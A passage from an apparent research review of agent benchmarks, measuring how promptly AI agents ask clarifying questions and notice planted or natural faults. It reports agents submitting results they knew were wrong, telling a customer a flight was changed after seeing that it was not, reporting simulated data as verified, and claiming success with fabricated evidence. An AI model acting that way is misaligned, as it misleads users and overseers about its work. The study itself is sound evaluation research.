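| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
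| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models had the skill to do most of these tasks, so the losses came mainly from not getting the answers. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task. Each task has about four blockers and each question resolves at most one, so the model could have resolved at most about a quarter of the blockers.

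The size of the losses also depends on the design, because an agent passes only if it resolves every blocker. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's score on the database tasks. With one blocker per task, an agent that asked just as often would lose far less.

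An agent can notice that something is wrong and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues classified each model's failures, and 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of those, the agent had explicit evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked. Typically, it had reasoned that the task was impossible, then returned an empty result. The detection delay for such a run would be infinite if measured by the agent's questions, but finite and possibly short if measured by what the agent wrote.

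### Ask-F1 has no clock

Trinh and colleagues score asking with Ask-F1, which combines two quantities:

- Precision = relevant questions / all questions
- Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

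Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions, so a model can score lower on it than others and still complete more tasks. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass@3. It asked 4.7 questions per task, and although nearly three-quarters of them were irrelevant, it still got enough of the answers it needed.

Ask-F1 doesn't depend on when the agent asks. In an invented example, two agents work for 40 steps on the same task with five blockers. Each asks five questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four blockers. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so both agents have an Ask-F1 of 0.8 regardless of when they ask.

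| Blocker | Becomes visible | Prompt agent asks | Late agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 22 |
| B | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 23 |
| C | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 24 |
| D | Step 13 | Step 15 | Step 25 |
| E | Step 16 | Never | Never |

The prompt agent asks about each of the four within two steps. The late agent guesses four times, bases its whole query on those guesses, and asks only when the query returns nonsense. With each delay capped at 20 steps and blocker E counted as 20 for both, the mean delay is 5.0 steps for the prompt agent and 16.6 for the late one. Both agents fail the task because neither asks about blocker E, so the final result doesn't distinguish them either.

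The same omission affects training. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of blockers found. Precision and recall both improved on tasks the model hadn't seen, and training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks. But a relevant question gets the same 0.3 whether the agent asks it before or after building on a guess. The reward encourages asking early only indirectly, if an agent that waits runs out of steps before it has asked everything.

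Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent interrupts a user whose request was complete. Its precision metric counts irrelevant questions, but only in tasks where the agent needed to ask something. A timing study would also need tasks with nothing missing, to catch an agent that asks promptly only because it asks constantly.

### What a log needs

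The log of a HiL-Bench run already has part of what is needed to calculate a delay for each blocker. It contains every question in order, and the tool's reply shows which blocker the question resolved. To get from there to a delay, researchers would have to record for each blocker:

- the step at which the agent's input first made the blocker visible;
- the first action that relied on a guess about it, if there was one;
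- the step of the first relevant question, and the step at which the agent first used the answer;
- for a blocker the agent never asked about, how long the run continued and why it ended.

For each blocker, the benchmark's list gives the type, a description, the answer and some sample questions, but no location. Annotators could add the locations, since they planted the blockers. Software could then mark the step at which the agent first opened the relevant file or table.

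This works best for contradictions, which become visible at the step when the agent has read both statements. Missing information is harder because no line in any file shows that a definition is absent. The agent becomes more certain that it is absent with each likely place it checks. Researchers could start timing when the agent first reads the undefined term, or when it has looked everywhere the definition might reasonably be. The first option penalizes an agent for searching before it asks, and the second does not penalize an agent for searching too long, so reporting both would be sensible.

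The tool can also distort the delay. Its language model recognized 91% of the valid questions in a test against human labels, so agents sometimes get "irrelevant question" in reply to a good one. If an agent then rephrases the question three steps later, the measured delay is three steps too long. The delay should be measured up to the first question that a human reader would consider relevant, even if the tool rejected it.

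### Right answers without a question

HiL-Bench deliberately uses facts that an agent could not guess. *EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when guessing is easier. The agents see video from a camera worn by the user, such as a pair of smart glasses, while they operate simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. For example, the user might ask for "one like this" with two different objects on the table. The agent's first question gets a fixed reply that settles which object the user means.

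The score depends only on the final state of the website, such as what is in the shopping cart. An agent that guesses therefore gets full marks if it guesses right or later corrects a wrong guess.

Chen and colleagues therefore reviewed the runs of GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. For each success, the researchers read everything the agent had seen up to the step where it selected the item it kept, and judged whether that was enough to identify the right object.

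| What the agent had when it selected the item | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| An answer from the user | 3 |
| Enough evidence without asking | 3 |
| At least two plausible objects that called for different choices | 69 |
| Unclear from the record | 3 |

In 88% of the successful runs, the agent chose while the request was still ambiguous. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded in 23 of its 28 runs, and in 20 of those 23 it had not resolved the ambiguity.

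The four models succeeded in 70% of their runs while hardly ever asking. A blind guess would be right half the time with two equally likely objects and a third of the time with three, so something in the video or the wording probably made the intended object more likely than the others. The reviewers judged whether the evidence settled which object was meant, which is a stricter standard than whether it favored one. An agent that is 80% sure has less reason to ask when it can still remove a wrong item from the cart than when it is about to pay for it.

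Across all six main models, agents asked in only 3 of the 168 runs in which the video arrived while they worked. In all three, the agent asked before selecting anything and then succeeded. These agents would look excellent if judged by the average time of the first question, because that average excludes the 165 runs in which they never asked.

Agents asked more often in a second set of tasks, which combined ambiguity with changes to the request or the scene. Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained the clarifying reply in 26 of 68 such tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 9 of 68. Chen and colleagues don't explain the increase. The requests were different and the agents had 30 steps instead of 20, and either difference could have contributed.

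### The same model can ask often or hardly ever

Most of the models in the older studies are now obsolete, and newer ones do much better on HiL-Bench. On Trinh and colleagues' public leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard doesn't specify its metric, but the scores are consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks each model passed. They can't be compared with the paper's results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined pass@3 of 24%.

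A newer model is not automatically better at asking. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3 on the leaderboard, below its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 39.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, below Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.7. Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so these drops could be partly chance.

GPT-6.1 Terra scores 68.0 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard. Agents that can't ask questions almost never pass HiL-Bench tasks, so it must have asked many relevant ones. But it asked only once in EgoUseBench's 28 ambiguous tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 61.3 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard and never asked a question in those 28 tasks.

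Differences in the instructions probably explain part of this. Agents in HiL-Bench are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't find something out for themselves. EgoUseBench's prompt lists asking as one of the available actions, along with searching and finishing. The kind of missing information also differs. An agent that searches for the meaning of a "quick pit stop" finds no possible answer, whereas an agent that looks at a table with two objects on it immediately sees a plausible answer and may not notice the second.

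EgoUseBench can't distinguish an agent that overlooked the second object from one that saw it and accepted the risk, because both choose without asking. It would help to ask the agent after each selection whether any other object fits the request. Researchers would need to do this in a copy of the run, so that the question doesn't alert the agent in the original.

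## Experiments that plant faults during a run

In fault injection, researchers deliberately cause a problem at a chosen step of an agent's run. The test software changes the agent's request to a tool or the tool's response, so researchers can tell from the log exactly when the problem started. When an agent makes a mistake by itself, they have to work out afterwards where it went wrong. Engineers have long used fault injection to test hardware and software, and robotics researchers do the same with physical disturbances in simulation.

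### One planted fault, step by step

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that has to change a customer's reservation. The test software blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. If the agent reads the reservation again, it will find it unchanged. The table compares two runs with this fault. The step numbers and the last row are invented.

| Event | Run A | Run B |
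| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault: the tool falsely reports success | Step 6 | Step 6 |
| Evidence: the agent reads the unchanged reservation | Step 9 | Step 7 |
| Consequence: the agent tells the customer that it changed the flight | Step 7 | Step 8 |
| Recognition: the agent says that the change failed | Step 10 | Never |

Both agents gave the customer the same false information. In run A, the agent had no evidence against the success message when it wrote to the customer, and it noticed the problem one step after reading the reservation. In run B, the agent had already read the unchanged reservation and made the false claim anyway.

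Fault injection sets the step at which the agent receives false information, but the agent makes no mistake until it relies on that information. In run A, the agent noticed the problem four steps after the fault and three steps after its own mistake. If the agent had checked the reservation first and reported the failure, it would have made no mistake.

### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared faults that come with an error message to faults that don't. Six models attempted 24 tasks in simulated systems for trading, travel booking, file management and similar work. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each run had either no fault or one of these four:

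- **Timeout:** the tool returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the software reports that the tool is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects an argument as unknown.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds, but the result is wrong. For example, a number is off by 20% to 60%, or a list lacks an item.

The first three faults are loud and the last is quiet. The median fault came at step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions had a median of seven calls. Timeouts and corrupted values came at a median of step 2. The other two came later, at a median of step 5, because the software had to wait for the agent to call a particular tool. Kraishan excluded the 226 of 1,920 runs in which the planned fault never occurred.

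A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but was not told whether the run had a fault.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
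| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because timeouts and corrupted values came equally early.

In the first row, the judge also found a reported problem in 26.8% of clean runs, even though the tool call had succeeded. If the same share of runs with a corrupted value would have been labeled this way without the fault, agents noticed only about 44% of the corrupted values, since (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) = 0.44. The judge read no further than the next message, so an agent that noticed two steps later was counted as missing the fault. These results give only the first point of a cumulative detection curve.

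Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and the missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered that rate. Corrupted values look harmless on this measure partly because they changed what the agent read but not the simulated system, so an agent can tell its user the wrong fuel level and still leave the system in the right state.

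Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups did not differ significantly in recovery. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check every result, but they still noticed only about 60% of the corrupted values.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar gap. They recorded runs with working tools, then reran each task with one tool response changed. Five agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed or changed its format, but only 48% of those in which it returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave the 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's response included the year. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to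 10 out of 10, but barely helped with stale data.

### Swapping London for Manchester

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) changed the agent's request instead of the tool's result. The test software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London received the weather in Manchester. Other swaps changed a patient's identifier or moved a date by 180 days. The agent could not prevent the swap, so it had to notice that the result was wrong and repeat the call.

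Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, attempted the tasks with and without a swap, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs. The swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without errors after the swap, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. All seven models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Gurram counted an answer as correct only if the agent also made every required call with the right arguments, so an agent that succeeded despite the swap had usually repeated the call correctly. In the 376 pairs, agents got 277 tasks right without the swap and 91 of those right with it, so they noticed and fixed the problem roughly a third of the time.

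Across all pairs, agents got 286 tasks right without the swap but wrong with it. In 157 of these, they never repeated the call with the correct argument. In another 39, they declined to answer, perhaps because they had noticed the problem but couldn't fix it. The scoring can't confirm this because it is based only on calls and answers, not on any doubts the agent expressed.

The swap made almost no difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only because that model made no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with a planned swap. An agent that doesn't use its tools can't be misled by them, so it appears robust. The measured effect also depends on the scoring method. When a panel of three language models compared each answer with a description of the task, the measured increase in errors was only 2.5 points on the same 1,085 pairs.

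### Missing the evidence or never seeing it

An experiment might replace a weather tool's result with one for Manchester, a city the agent didn't ask about. If the result contains only a temperature, nothing in the agent's input shows the swap, so missing it is no sign of inattention. If the result also names Manchester, an agent that misses the swap has overlooked clear evidence.

He and colleagues' main objection to fault-injection tests is that they often combine these two cases. They planted faults in 120 airline and retail cases and collected 1,191 runs from five agents. They used only cases in which the agent could have found contradicting evidence before it needed the affected fact. They then located the step at which the evidence appeared in each run and the step at which the agent first used the fact, and sorted the runs into three groups:

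- The evidence appeared before the first use.
- The evidence appeared only afterwards.
- The evidence never appeared.

For two of the four faults, the evidence came in the same tool result as the fault, so every run was in the first group. One of these faults changed a return flight's date so that it conflicted with the outbound flight, and agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. The other changed the payment type, and agents relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

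In the blocked reservation change, the evidence appeared only if the agent read the reservation again, and the agents differed greatly in whether they did:

| Agent | Evidence before first use | Evidence only afterwards | No evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

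Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of these 141 runs, or 72%. They had already read the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those 101 runs. They read it afterwards in 27 and never read it in 57. Across all 141 runs, agents had this evidence before first use in 57, and they relied on the false message in 17 of those, or 30%.

GPT-5.6 Luna made this mistake in 1 of 29 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made it in all 30. Luna always reread the reservation before using the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, so the results don't show how it would have responded to the evidence.

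Sorting the runs also helps to identify a remedy, since an agent that doesn't look for evidence needs a different fix from one that ignores it. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number that reread it before using the result fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false message rose from 76 to all 115.

In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent no longer stood by the false claim at the end. But it still stood by the claim in 14 of the 17 runs where it had the evidence before its mistake. A score based on the final message would count the 26 runs as noticing, although the agent had already relied on the false message in each of them.

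The same objection applies to Kraishan's corrupted values. An agent can see that a fuel level above the tank's capacity is wrong, but a plausible wrong price may not contradict anything the agent has read. Agents missed 41% of the corrupted values, but Kraishan didn't sort the runs by whether the agent's input contained evidence of the error, so we don't know how many of the missed values the agents could have recognized as wrong.

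### Whether the label matches the log

An automatic label such as "noticed the fault" can be wrong even when the evidence is clear. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited several such labels. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. One label recorded a check whenever the agent re-entered a calculation in a later step.

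In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step, without comment or a second calculation, and got the right answer. The label recorded no check. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Among the faults for which they could determine what happened next, silent overrides made up 57% for this model and between 10% and 85% for the other models.

The log doesn't show whether the model noticed the 5 or worked out the product itself. Either way, a judge looking for an explicit comment would count the fault as missed. Detection rates based on what agents write can therefore understate how often agents avoid an error.

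The label also recorded checks that never happened. One of the researchers reviewed 81 runs, chosen partly because the automatic labels had flagged them, and disagreed with the label in 14. In 12 of those, the label recorded a check when there was none, for example when an agent stuck in a loop kept repeating a calculation. Agreement between the researcher and the label was only 0.29 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two annotators who could not see the labels agreed no better with each other, so a badly written rule does not fully explain the problem.

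Questions about whether the agent reported a problem seem easier to answer consistently. The judge's agreement with a human was 0.69 in Kraishan's study and 0.72 to 0.78 for the "failure detection" label in Mazumder and Lia's.

Adeniji and colleagues also found that checking depends on the task. On the arithmetic problems, three models repeated 41% to 70% of the calculations that had returned a wrong result. On chemistry problems with the same calculator, none of the five models repeated any of the 278 such calculations. Agents also used a wrong molecular property from a database in 681 of 702 cases. A model can work out 2 × 3 without a calculator, but it usually has no independent way to check a molecule's energy. The size of the planted errors also differed between the tasks, which may explain part of the difference in checking.

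### Do planted faults resemble natural mistakes?

Some planted faults are modeled on problems that developers have reported. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists fault types such as stale data and false reports of success, and links some types to public bug reports. However, the two reports it cites for plausible but wrong data describe models that invented data, not tools that returned wrong data.

This difference could affect how soon an agent notices. When a tool returns a wrong value, the agent's plan may still be sound and can help expose the error, but an agent with a wrong plan may interpret later evidence to fit it. In 71 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, the first error was in the agent's plan or its beliefs about the task. Tests that corrupt tool results may therefore make agents look quicker to notice mistakes than they are.

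*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides some evidence that planted failures differ from natural ones, although it tests software that monitors agents rather than the agents themselves. The monitors detected many planted loops and tool failures. But in 30 runs without planted faults, 11 of which failed, they ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. In seven of the 11 failures, the agent stopped without giving an answer, a type of failure Dubey had not planted. The sample is small, and the monitors had been calibrated under different settings.

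Planted errors can have limited value even when they look natural. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted multiplication errors covered nearly all the types that the model made by itself, but training on them didn't teach models to correct themselves.

### Early and late faults

Planting faults early gives agents more time to notice them, so agents notice a larger share. For example, in a ten-step run, an agent that always takes five steps to notice a fault will notice one planted at step 2 but not one planted at step 8. Planting faults early can also raise the average delay among noticed faults, because agents have time to notice late faults only if they do so quickly.

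Planting faults early in a run may be realistic, since natural mistakes can start even earlier. Kraishan's median fault came at step 3 of about 7, while natural mistakes in one set of runs that Wang and colleagues studied began a median of 18% of the way through. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, compared early and late faults directly. They divided 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Misleading advice about which method to use lowered accuracy by about 31 points when it came early and 37 when it came late. Changes to units lowered it by about 4 points early and 11 late. The researchers suggest that late faults leave less opportunity for correction.

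The number of turns before a fault had a visible effect varied with the type of fault. With false citations, 74% of failures appeared at least two turns later, while 84% appeared immediately when the fault confused correlation with causation. Once the effects had spread beyond the turn in which they first appeared, agents recovered in only 17.1% of cases.

Planting faults at random creates a different bias. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, every calculator call had the same chance of a fault, so agents that were stuck and made many calls received more faults. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, runs with faults were about 26 points less accurate than runs without them. Comparing runs by whether the first call had a fault, which doesn't depend on the agent's later behavior, reduced the difference to 8.4 points.

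### Which studies count steps

Kraishan, Gurram, and Adeniji et al. report whether agents noticed, checked or avoided a fault, but not how many steps this took. Mazumder and Lia mark the step at which a faulty run first differs from the clean one, but score the agent's response as pass or fail.

Other studies do measure time, but not how long the agent takes to notice a fault. Lyu and colleagues count turns from the fault to its first visible effect, and Dubey counts steps from the fault to a monitor's alarm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) controls the number of actions between a stale or missing observation and an attempt at recovery. This can show the harm a delay causes, but not how long an agent would take to notice.

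He and colleagues come closest to measuring detection latency, because they locate both the fault and the evidence. They report the number of steps between the evidence and the agent's first reliance on the fault. To measure latency, they would also need to record the step at which the agent first rejected the false information.

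## Annotated runs: when agents notice their own mistakes

In three studies from the second half of 2026, annotators read agents' runs and marked mistakes that nobody had planted. The results seem to conflict. Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired about half of their errors, usually within a few steps. Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom acted on evidence of a mistake and never fully repaired one. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful runs contained a repaired error, while failed runs often became unrecoverable within a step of the decisive mistake.

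| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1,184 failed, 610 successful | 95, all failed | 1,259, failed and successful |
| Tasks | Work in a command-line terminal | Mostly research questions, answered by teams of agents | Desktop applications and websites |
| Annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people finalized them | Claude alone | Two language models drafted the labels and three researchers checked them |
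| Moments marked | Decisive error, lock-in, first observable sign | Origin, contradicting evidence, response, symptom | Onset, recognition, recovery |

### A directory change that fails silently

In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, a simple mistake stayed hidden for a long time. The agent, running on GPT-5, had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder managed by the version-control program Git.

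| Step | What happened | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The command to enter the repository fails without printing anything, and the agent assumes it worked | Decisive error |
| 6 | The agent tries to create a branch, again sees no output, and starts building the site in the wrong directory | Lock-in |
| 7–22 | The agent writes every page in the wrong directory, with no error message | |
| 23 | The agent tries to add its files to the repository, and Git replies that there is no repository here | First observable sign |

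Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. Here it came four steps after the decisive error and 17 steps before anything looked wrong.

A successful directory change also prints nothing, so the agent could not tell from the empty output at step 2 whether the change had worked. If delay is measured from when clear evidence appears, the agent had no delay before step 23. But it could have checked its current directory at any time with one short command, and the 21 steps counted from onset reflect its failure to do so.

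The lock-in label is more doubtful. Files in the wrong directory can usually be moved to the right one, so a more careful agent might still have recovered at step 23. Step 6 marks the point after which this agent did nothing to fix the problem. Restarting the agent many times from later steps, as Shen and colleagues did, would show whether the run could still have succeeded after step 6.

### How quickly failed runs lock in

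Zhao and colleagues started with 3,843 completed runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from nearly every combination of seven models and three agent frameworks. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers left out runs that crashed or timed out, which may have removed some of the runs in which agents struggled longest.

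Two people finalized the labels for every failed run. They agreed closely on the three moments (weighted κ of at least 0.94), probably partly because both had started from the same draft by Claude.

Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first observable sign at about step 16. Within a run, the agent had a median of only one step to recover between the decisive error and lock-in. This is shorter than the roughly five-step gap between the two medians because the recovery windows varied widely. The agent had no steps to recover in 39% of failed runs and more than ten in 239 runs.

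The same caution applies to the finding that signs of failure appear about ten steps after the decisive error. The ten-step figure is the difference between two medians, and the later median covers only runs in which a sign appeared.

Most decisive errors were mistaken beliefs or misused information. In 31% of failed runs, the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked, and in 15% it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. In one case, the terminal reported that `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and set up the whole task somewhere else. Its later commands were unlikely to produce an error message, because they were valid and only the location was wrong.

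Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents spent most of their time on after lock-in:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
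| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong. An evaluation that measured delay up to their first expression of doubt would give them a finite, perhaps short, delay, even though they never found the mistake. This is a good reason to count recognition only when the agent identifies the right problem, or at least to record separately whether it did.

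Error signals appeared in about the same share of successful runs (74%) as failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends more on whether the agent acts on a signal than on whether one appears.

This is probably partly true, but the comparison is biased against failed runs. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the median lock-in comes about four steps before the median first sign, so many agents may have had nothing to respond to in time. Comparing responses within, say, three steps of each signal would remove this bias.

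### Evidence that no agent acted on

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University examined 95 failed runs for anything that should have exposed the mistake. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures by two multi-agent systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, while CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a team of experts for each task.

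A separate instance of Claude read each run and filled in a record with 38 fields. No human checked a sample of the records, so there is no measure of how often a person would agree with them. Every label points to a specific step, so readers can check it. In 59% of the Who&When runs, the step Claude marked as the origin of the mistake was within one step of an existing human label.

In those runs, the mistake began a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom came a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run. Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step where the agent gives its final wrong answer or the run ends. An early mistake that reaches the final answer will therefore have a large gap even if its effects were obvious much sooner, so the gap doesn't measure how well the mistakes were hidden.

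The findings about evidence are more informative:

| Contradicting evidence before the failure | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| In an agent's input, but never mentioned | 41 |
| Acknowledged, but the agent continued unchanged | 19 |
| Acted on by an agent | 7 |
| Apparently never seen by an agent | 1 |
| None found | 27 |

Evidence of the mistake was therefore present in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence and did not act on it.

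In the 41 runs where the agent never mentioned the evidence, it showed no sign of recognition, so its detection delay can't be measured within the run. The delay can be measured in the 19 runs where the agent acknowledged the evidence but failed to respond properly. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Drawing more attention to the evidence might help in the 41 runs, but it would be unlikely to help this agent, which needed a rule against reporting a result as verified while a known contradiction remained.

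The 72% may be too high because of hindsight. Claude was searching runs already known to have failed for evidence against a mistake it had already identified. An agent mid-task has to pick out that evidence from everything else on the page. Only 4% of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues studied consisted of continuing despite contrary evidence, but they classified what triggered each error, whereas Wang and colleagues counted evidence that appeared at any time before the failure.

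Problems were flagged in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged them in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the mistake. In a typical case, Magentic-One's orchestrator noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but it kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

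None of the 34 responses succeeded, but this follows almost entirely from how Wang and colleagues chose the mistakes. For each run, they recorded the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any mistake the agent had fully repaired. Their data contain such repairs. In 11 runs, the human label was on an earlier step than Claude's, and in most of these the earlier step was a real error that the agents later fixed.

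In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator, and the software running the agents then ended the run by submitting a final answer that no agent had produced. An agent that hadn't noticed its mistake by then might have noticed it later, so these runs should count as right-censored rather than as permanent misses.

### Errors that agents repaired without help

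Duan and colleagues marked every error they could find, including those that agents repaired. Their dataset, ReInBench, has 986 desktop runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, and 273 web runs by an agent using GPT-5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash annotated the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label and discussed the full run whenever the two models disagreed. They didn't publish a measure of agreement among themselves.

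In one web run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar at step 3 when it meant to click the departure field. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognized the problem at step 5, and reopened the airline's site at step 8. It took two steps from the mistaken click to recognize the problem and five to recover.

| | Desktop | Web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Repaired by the agent | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
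| Median steps from onset to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

Agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied more, though on desktop tasks agents repaired 73% of the errors they visibly recognized within two steps of recognizing them.

These delays describe only the errors that agents repaired. The one-step figure comes from 553 errors, or 39% of the 1,403. It leaves out 172 that agents repaired without visibly recognizing them and 678 that they never repaired. Agents may have noticed many of those 678 without fixing them, but the published results don't include how many, so the share of errors with visible recognition could be anywhere from 39% to 88%.

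Including the unrepaired errors makes recovery look much slower. About half of the repaired desktop errors were fixed within two steps, but those were only about 27% of all desktop errors. A cumulative curve of the share of all errors repaired would not reach 50% for desktop agents until most of the slow recoveries had happened. It would never reach 50% for web agents, because they repaired only a third of their errors.

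The three desktop models differed in how often they recovered from errors but not in their median recovery time. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 53% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 44%. On the wider set of shared tasks, each had a median recovery time of two steps, so reporting only that median would have hidden the difference between them.

Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Partial repair may still help, because the partly repaired runs probably involved harder tasks. These runs all had at least two errors, whereas many runs in the other groups may have had just one. Some errors didn't prevent success even when left unrepaired, since agents completed some tasks without repairing any.

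After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their own repairs, but some types of error are also easier to fix than others. An agent that has repaired one click on the wrong field can probably repair a second, even if it learned nothing from the first. A better test would compare the repair rate for these later errors with the rate for first errors of the same type in other runs.

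### Why the studies disagree about noticing

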